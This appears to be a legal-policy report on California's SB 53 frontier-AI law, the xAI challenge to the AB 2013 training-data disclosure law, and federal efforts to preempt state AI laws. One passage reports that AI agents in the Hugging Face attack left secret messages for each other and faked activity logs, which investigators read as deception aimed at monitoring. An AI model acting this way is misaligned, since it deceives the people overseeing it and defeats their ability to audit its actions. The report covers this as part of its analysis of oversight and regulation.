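MultiState notes that the 72-hour deadline was among the provisions that survived the negotiation. The choice of regulator may matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services can write rules as well as enforce the act. The department might therefore be able to tell developers how specific their frameworks must be, whereas California's attorney general has to work with whatever framework a company writes.

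### The incentive to promise little

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, while the government checks their claims. Legislators then don't have to guess which tests will matter in two years, and a company can hardly complain that its own rule is unworkable. But a company that writes its own rules also decides how much the state can sue it over.

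Suppose one developer promises to run a particular hacking test on every model and not to release any model that scores above 50%. Another promises to assess hacking risks and apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. The state could prove a breach of the first promise with a single test result but would struggle to prove a breach of the second, so a company that fears penalties has a reason to write the second kind. SB 53 limits this somewhat, because a framework must address thresholds to comply. According to Ziosi, California still has to decide how much detail to require.

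The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large ones from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans do little against vagueness, since a vague promise is hard to prove false. They are more useful against a company that promises little in its framework but boasts about its precautions elsewhere. To be safe from both rules, the company would have to be modest in its publicity too, and could lose customers as a result.

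SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but this exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. Under the statute's text, a company that breaks a clear promise has violated the law even if it sincerely believed it had kept the promise, though a court might consider the violation less severe.

A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute does not expressly require the company to wait before acting on the change, so it could apparently relax a rule, release a model under it and publish the change a few weeks later.

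### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous threshold

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI seemed to have released the model without these safeguards.

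OpenAI answered that it had not needed the safeguards. It read the framework as requiring them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy.

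Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also said OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

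A court would have to interpret the framework first. In contract disputes, judges often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. That approach would favour the state, because OpenAI alone wrote the framework. OpenAI could reply that a company should not pay a penalty without fair notice of what the rule required. The state's argument seems stronger here, because otherwise a company would benefit from writing an unclear framework.

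The clarification in OpenAI's safety report also creates a problem for the company. If it changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification. If it only explained the rule, the original wording alone has to support OpenAI's reading.

Even on that reading, somebody has to decide whether the model was autonomous. Without a good test for autonomy, OpenAI's confidence is harder to accept and a violation is harder for the state to prove. A more careful framework would state what the company does when it can't measure a capability, but SB 53 does not specify whether the framework must treat that capability as present or absent.

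The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action followed. The office might have rejected the complaint, investigated it privately, or had more urgent cases.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, which looks stronger than the first. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assess every new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier.

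Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. It did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

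If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it probably broke its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of the assessments and their results. OpenAI might argue that its older system covers the same risks under different names. That argument could work for cyber offence, where OpenAI had rated Astra "critical", but it seems much weaker for a risk that the older system omits.

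If a court counted one violation per release, the maximum fine would be $3 million. If it counted each of the four missing tiers separately for each release, there would be 12 violations and a maximum fine of $12 million. Neither amount would do much to deter a company of OpenAI's size, so bad publicity may hurt the company more.

### A model used only inside the company

The Midas Project found both alleged breaches by comparing public documents. That would be much harder with a model OpenAI never released, because SB 53 does not require a developer to publish a risk report on a model until it deploys the model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation.

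Its framework must still address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't compare them with the framework, and enforcement depends on state officials and on employees willing to come forward.

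Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is plausible for most of the listed incidents, since nobody has reported a death or damage close to $1 billion.

Whether the attack fits the deception category is less clear. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack, which found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which OpenAI probably did not design to provoke deception. The state would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow gave his answer before these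 findings came out, so it may not settle the question.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to examining just 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and other companies opposed it.

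In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. That standard would fit the Hugging Face attack much better than a test based on 50 casualties.

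### SB 53 and California's suit against OpenAI

California's November suit over the attack does not rely directly on SB 53. On the first page of the complaint, the Attorney General cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's nuisance provisions.

The state could use SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices, because SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53, and it accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies in order to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state describing the case as enforcing consumer-protection laws and abating a nuisance. The suit therefore probably does not depend on SB 53 even indirectly, though the state could add that theory later.

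The reasons for this have to be inferred, but the most likely one is that SB 53 doesn't provide the remedies Bonta wants. He wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up its profits from unsafe testing, but SB 53 gives the attorney general only a capped penalty. A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would also contradict the state's own emergency office.

A claim that OpenAI broke its framework might also be difficult to prove. The "internal policies" in the complaint may not be the framework that OpenAI published, and the state would have to identify a specific promise in that framework. OpenAI published its new framework in May, when some of the earlier incidents occurred, so the two sides could argue about which version applied. Bonta may also have preferred older laws because federal officials are trying to displace state AI statutes.

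### Enforcement and proposed changes

In November 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. By September 2026, Bonta was saying that the office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). But no SB 53 lawsuit or penalty had become public by early December, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

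The absence of cases is weak evidence of whether developers are complying. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, to lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency and make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents. The disclosure rule matters most for cases like the Hugging Face incident, where nobody was hurt and a lower casualty threshold would have made no difference.

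## Constitutional challenges to disclosure duties

SB 53 requires companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. The First Amendment restricts this kind of requirement, known as compelled speech, as well as censorship. In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI is challenging another California law on First Amendment grounds. That law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI lost the first ruling and appealed. The appeal also matters for safety laws, because the judges may decide how sceptical courts should be of AI disclosure duties in general.

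### What AB 2013 demands

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, regardless of the company's size or whether the system is free. It applies to systems released since January 2022.

The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the twelve topics the summary must cover. Four concern where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected and first used it. Five concern what the datasets contain, including their size (a general range is enough), the types of data, and any copyrighted or personal material. The developer must also explain how the datasets serve the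 system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data (data generated for training).

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to the federal government. It has no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis named California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

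The summaries so far are very general. OpenAI lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners and information from users. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted its own summary the next day, saying the summary revealed no trade secrets. PPC Land (2026) reports that California would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI anyway, so the court held that the company faced a credible threat and could sue.

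### Three tests for compelled speech

Courts generally treat a requirement to speak like a ban on speaking, since both change what the speaker says. But they are more tolerant of rules about commercial speech, such as advertising and product labels. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three constitutional tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

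| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | California's prospects with AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what somebody says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Poor |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Very good |

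Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. The Court reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding a plain fact about its own service, while its customers benefit from knowing it.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed this test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". xAI overstates *NIFLA* by citing it as a strict-scrutiny case, because the Court concluded that the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, the level that *Central Hudson* uses. The Court also said it was not questioning purely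 factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, which helps California.

Since then, companies have argued that many other subjects are controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld Berkeley's notice about mobile phone radiation, but courts have blocked cancer warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

The choice of test can decide a case, as it did when the platform X challenged a California law that required it to report how it moderated posts. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law in December 2023, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the same provisions were probably unconstitutional.

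The challenge to AB 2013 could end the same way. Under *Zauderer*, California needs only a reasonable link between the summaries and an interest such as helping people choose a chatbot. Under strict scrutiny, xAI could defeat the law by pointing to a less intrusive way of informing consumers, such as the test results it already publishes for its models, which it says are more informative to customers than a description of the data. Under *Central Hudson*, the result would depend on evidence about how useful the summaries are.

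### How the trial judge chose

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California denied xAI a preliminary injunction against AB 2013. Bernal started from strict scrutiny because the law makes companies address the public directly, but found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they give potential users information about a product.

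xAI objects that commercial speech does no more than propose a transaction, and that it has no economic motive to publish its data sources. In Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a nonprofit and 28 scholars and groups answer that the Supreme Court wrote only that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. They also note that a drug company has no economic motive to list dangerous interactions. The second answer is the better one. If a company's reluctance were enough to take a disclosure outside commercial speech, states could use the lenient tests only for facts that companies would have published anyway.

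xAI also argued that California wanted to change what its models say by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal replied that the phrase xAI quoted about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates a model's answers. A Senate analysis did mention helping to "identify and mitigate biases", so xAI had some basis for the charge. But telling the public where data came from is still a long way from telling a developer which data to use.

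Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising. That choice seems hard to reconcile with the Berkeley case, in which the Ninth Circuit expressly applied *Zauderer* to a law that was not aimed at deception. Under *Central Hudson*, the stricter test, Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it probably would. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, though evidence might later show that the law requires more than it needs to.

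### The appeal

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, told the Ninth Circuit in May that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its own brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The nonprofit's brief says xAI no longer disputes that the summaries are factual and uncontroversial. If so, xAI's speech claim depends on keeping *Zauderer* out of the case altogether.

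The judges heard argument on 18 November, when Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. They had not published a decision by 28 November. The law is in force, and Bernal has paused the trial court case.

The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the judges could rule narrowly, for instance by holding that xAI has not shown enough under any plausible test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that supporters of AI regulation are still worried because a broad ruling for strict scrutiny could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other statutes. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the suit, put xAI's chance of winning at "probably pretty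 low".

### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. xAI says AB 2013 takes its trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that the owner has tried to keep secret. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that competitors could use the sources and sizes of its datasets to find the gaps in their own.

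The main precedent for challenging a disclosure duty as a taking of property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to register its pesticides for sale. The company objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when assessing competitors' products.

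The result depended on when Monsanto submitted each piece of data. Between October 1972 and September 1978 the statute promised confidentiality, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, and disclosing those secrets could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the agency might disclose it and accepted those terms in return for permission to sell. Monsanto also lost on the data from before October 1972, when nobody had promised it confidentiality and the industry was already heavily regulated.

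xAI started developing models in the spring of 2023 and gave its first model, Grok-1, a limited release that November. A California legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it in September. xAI therefore could not have known about the duty when it chose the data for Grok-1. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the law, so it has a much weaker complaint about any data that it acquired for those models. If it reused data from 2023, a court would have to decide whether the date of acquisition or of release matters.

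Even for Grok-1, xAI had no promise of confidentiality like the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. Ordinary trade-secret law protects companies from theft and misuse, but it does not guarantee that a state will never require disclosure. But chatbots in 2023 were far less regulated than pesticides, so xAI had less reason to expect a disclosure duty.

California also gives xAI nothing comparable to a pesticide registration in return for disclosure. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers, holding that permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special government benefit. A court would have to decide whether selling a chatbot is more like selling a pesticide or an ordinary product such as raisins. Drug companies have a similar dispute with Oregon over price reporting. Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026)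 reports their objection to a Ninth Circuit ruling that companies in a highly regulated industry cannot expect confidentiality.

xAI would prefer to avoid the question of expectations. Its first argument is that AB 2013 destroys the right to exclude others, which is the essence of a trade secret, and that this is automatically a taking. Only if that fails does it rely on the usual balancing test, which considers the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

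Bernal did not have to settle any of this, because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough. xAI said that datasets can give a company an advantage, but not that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can probably provide more specifics later in the case, since courts let companies file sensitive details under seal.

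Supporters of AB 2013 compare the summaries it requires to ingredient labels. The comparison helps California defend the law against free-speech claims, but not necessarily against property claims. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required disclosure of cigarette ingredients because it threatened to destroy trade secrets. But that law covered the ingredients of each brand, whereas AB 2013 requires a high-level summary.

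Even a good takings claim might leave AB 2013 in force. The Supreme Court refused Monsanto an injunction because the company could sue for compensation. xAI says California offers no way to obtain compensation, though owners can ordinarily claim it from a state in that state's own courts.

### Whether the law is too vague

Due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it demands and not to invite arbitrary enforcement. xAI complains that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The summary is also not limited to the twelve topics the law lists. The law refers in one place to data used in training and in another to data used in development, which could include much more.

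Bernal was mostly unpersuaded. He reasoned that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint, that the list of topics is fairly precise, and that a list does not have to be complete to give fair notice. He put off the question of how "training" differs from "development" until there was evidence about how the industry uses those words.

The vagueness claim is in some tension with the claim that the law takes xAI's trade secrets. If a short summary is enough, xAI has already complied without revealing a secret, and its property is at risk only if California demands much more. California could greatly weaken the takings claim by accepting summaries like the ones OpenAI and xAI have posted. But it would then struggle more to argue that the summaries help consumers, since "public internet data" could describe the training data of almost any chatbot.

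### Which disclosure duties are hardest to defend

A duty to report incidents confidentially to a regulator is probably the easiest to defend. The reports are mostly factual, covering details such as when an agent escaped and what it did. If the agency keeps them confidential, the company also keeps its trade secrets. In the Oregon drug-pricing case, *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit treated reports to a government as less suspect than statements a company must make to the public. PYMNTS notes that Oregon may publish a company's trade secrets only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest.

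However, a reporting duty can face strict scrutiny even when the reports are kept confidential. A California law required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and to give the assessments to the state on request. The state had to keep them confidential, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to give opinions about what was harmful. A duty to report what happened is therefore more likely to survive a challenge than a duty to report how dangerous a company thinks its model is.

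Requiring a dataset summary is somewhat riskier for the state because the summary is public and may expose trade secrets. But it consists mainly of facts about a product that people can use, so *Zauderer* fits well.

The developer's argument is stronger against a duty to publish a safety framework, such as the one in SB 53. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but not its opinions about controversial content or its reasons for them. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, by the law professor Goldman, reproduces the court's reasoning that writing a belief into a company policy does not turn it into commercial speech. By analogy, a statement that a developer tests every model for hacking ability is a factual statement about its practice, while an explanation of when a model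 becomes catastrophically dangerous is closer to an opinion. California's best answer is that the company writes the framework in its own words and can say that it considers the risk small.

The link to a sale is also weaker. People threatened by an AI-assisted biological attack may not be the company's customers, and a framework may cover models that the company never sells. That makes strict scrutiny more likely, though preventing mass deaths is a much more compelling state interest than helping people choose a chatbot. The developer would then argue that a confidential report could serve the same purpose. The state could reply that outsiders need to see the framework to notice when a company breaks it.

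Developers have their strongest case against a duty to publish assessments of their own models' dangers. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be implicitly distinguishing disclosures that explain how a product works from those that imply it is harmful. Medicine labels also undercut a manufacturer's marketing, but they usually report observed effects. An estimate of whether a model could evade human control is partly a forecast, and experts disagree about it. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

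The closest precedent may be California's climate law SB 261, which required companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. The Ninth Circuit suspended that duty for thousands of companies during an appeal, according to *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). It did not suspend a companion law on reporting emissions figures. The different outcomes are consistent with a distinction between requiring companies to publish judgments and requiring them to publish facts, but the court gave no reasons, as Morrison Foerster (2025) points out. At the argument in January 2026, however, the judges asked where to draw the line between standardised data and what FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* calls "judgment-driven narrative".

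In its takings argument, xAI criticises AB 2013 for not requiring developers to warn the public about dangers. By that reasoning, a state would have a better justification for exposing some trade secrets if it required developers to publish dangers, although that requirement would be more vulnerable as compelled speech. A state could reduce both problems by requiring companies to publish the tests they ran and the results, with sensitive details removed, and leaving any overall verdict to the companies.

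### The disagreement behind the tests

Supporters of disclosure laws rely on the legal scholar Robert Post's 2000 argument that commercial speech has constitutional value mainly because the public needs accurate information, so a duty to disclose more of it serves the First Amendment. A company that publishes its data sources is not professing a belief. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) takes a similar view and adds that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that shape public debate.

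The opposing premise is that freedom of speech includes the right not to say something, even if it is true. In its motion, xAI quotes a Supreme Court decision that extended this protection to "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". On this view, a business keeps that right when it sells something. PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, warns that under the Ninth Circuit's approach a state need only invoke "transparency" to justify requiring almost any disclosure about a product.

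Post's premise works well for a dataset summary but is less convincing for a danger assessment, where the state wants the company's judgment as well as its information. PhRMA's worry about limits is also reasonable, and Forrest's question to California suggests that at least one judge shares it. But *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Replacing it with strict scrutiny to stop the more intrusive demands would endanger many ordinary product labels.

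The Supreme Court may settle the matter in the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On 22 June 2026, the Court asked the federal government whether to take the case. Morgan (2026) writes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court makes such a request in only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. Bernal relied on the Ninth Circuit's *Stolfi* ruling to classify xAI's summaries as commercial speech. If the justices reject that ruling, California will have to defend AB 2013 on older precedents, even if it wins xAI's appeal first.

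## Federal challenges to state AI laws

xAI sued over AB 2013 on its own. In other cases it has had help from the federal government, which since December 2025 has had a policy of fighting state AI laws in court. The government's legal position is awkward, because federal law displaces state law mainly through statutes, and Congress has not passed a general one on AI.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he argues that fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He also accuses states of making companies build ideological bias into their models. The order names only one law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he says "may even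 force AI models to produce false results".

| Who must act | Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Launched 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 29 April |
| Commerce Department | Set terms that deny some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Depends on the list |
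| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws about AI output | 11 March 2026 | Proposal out by July |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law that preempts state ones | No date | Framework out in March |

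Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the Task Force a day early, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the Attorney General chairs it and that the Solicitor General's office, which argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, has a seat on it. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a second AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The January task force has the "sole responsibility" of challenging state laws.

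The Task Force can sue without waiting for Commerce's list of state laws. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the list was still missing seven weeks after its deadline. It must include laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An official who agreed with xAI about compelled speech could add SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to the list.

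The funding conditions could work without any court ruling. Congress set aside about $42 billion for broadband in 2021, and the order directs Commerce to withhold the part not needed to build networks from states on the list. Other agencies must consider similar conditions for their own grants. A state with an offending law could still qualify for those grants by promising not to enforce the law during the grant period.

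Congress controls federal spending. Courts have stopped presidents from adding grant conditions that Congress did not authorise, and the Supreme Court requires a condition to relate to the programme's purpose. A developer's safety plan has little to do with rural broadband. The order instructs the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI rules undermine broadband projects, apparently to establish that connection in case of a legal challenge.

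### What an executive order can do to a state statute

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot repeal SB 53 or excuse a company from obeying it. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law, but the president's policies do not. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas reconsider a death-penalty case, even to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. In 2020 it added that the enforcement priorities of federal officials do not displace state law either.

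A president can sometimes override state law if Congress has delegated that power. Trump's order cites no statute delegating that power for AI. It also requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and calls for legislation to preempt state rules, which would be unnecessary if the order could preempt them itself.

### Preemption without a federal AI statute

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law, and courts recognise several forms of it. SB 53 is a good test of preemption because it regulates frontier developers directly.

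Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. A 1978 law, for instance, bars states from regulating airline prices and routes. Congress has passed no such statute for frontier AI, so express preemption does not currently threaten California's AI laws.

Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states may not regulate it at all, even with rules that agree with federal law. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona penalty for immigrants who did not carry their federal registration papers, because Congress had occupied that field. To make this argument against state AI laws, the Justice Department could point to national security and to export controls on AI chips. But the export rules govern who may get the hardware, not how a developer assesses its models. It would be hard to persuade a judge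 that Congress had occupied the field, because it has passed almost no legislation there.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. No federal law forbids a developer to publish a safety framework, so a company can comply with California's SB 53 without violating federal law. The obstruction argument also fails unless SB 53 frustrates the purpose of an act of Congress, and Trump's wish for a "minimally burdensome" national policy is not an act of Congress.

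The order is meant to create a conflict through two agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is supposed to consider a disclosure standard for AI models. But the FCC's power to preempt state law depends on its power to regulate. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's attempt to ban all state net-neutrality rules after the agency disclaimed the authority to impose its own. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, which probably doesn't include training a language model.

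The Federal Trade Commission argues in a proposed policy statement that if a state makes a company alter a truthful answer, the company deceives its users, which federal law already forbids (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026). Colorado had already repealed the law that the proposal names (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

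This theory has a few problems. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not normally bind anyone. A model's score for a job applicant is a prediction, and it is often unclear what the "truthful" score would be. A company could also avoid deceiving people by telling them how it adjusts the scores. The theory does not apply to SB 53, because that law does not require a model to give any particular answer.

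### The dormant Commerce Clause after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, suits the administration's complaint about a patchwork of rules better than preemption does, because it doesn't depend on a federal statute.

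The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from outside the state, so the law in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa housed their pigs. The producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, because many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere and the older cases the producers relied on had involved states favouring their own consumers or companies.

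The producers also relied on a balancing test from 1970, under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost that argument too, but without a clear majority opinion. Some justices thought judges had no way to weigh money against the welfare of pigs, while six wanted to keep the test in some form. Challengers can still use it, but they can't be very confident of winning.

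SB 53 does not favour Californian companies and, if anything, burdens them most, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state. The burden is also small compared with rebuilding barns to comply with Proposition 12, California's pork law. A developer can write one framework that satisfies both California and New York, and can meet both states' incident-reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. The complaint that state laws create a patchwork would be much stronger if two states imposed incompatible requirements, for instance if one required a safeguard that another prohibited.

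SB 53 is more open to challenge than the pork law in one respect. The pork law applied to pork sold in California, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by its training of a model, wherever that happens. A company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to Californians could argue that California was directly regulating conduct in another state, which *Ross* did not clearly permit. No major developer is likely to be in that position.

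### xAI v. Weiser

The administration's first case concerned Colorado's SB 24-205, which covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and similar matters. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or religion. Developers had to disclose how they managed this risk, and businesses had to assess the impact of the systems they used every year.

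Even the Democrats who run Colorado had doubts about the law. Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" in a statement when he signed it in May 2024. According to the public radio station KUNC (2026), xAI's complaint quotes Polis and five other prominent Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, whom xAI was suing. They had already persuaded the legislature to delay the law's effective date to 30 June 2026.

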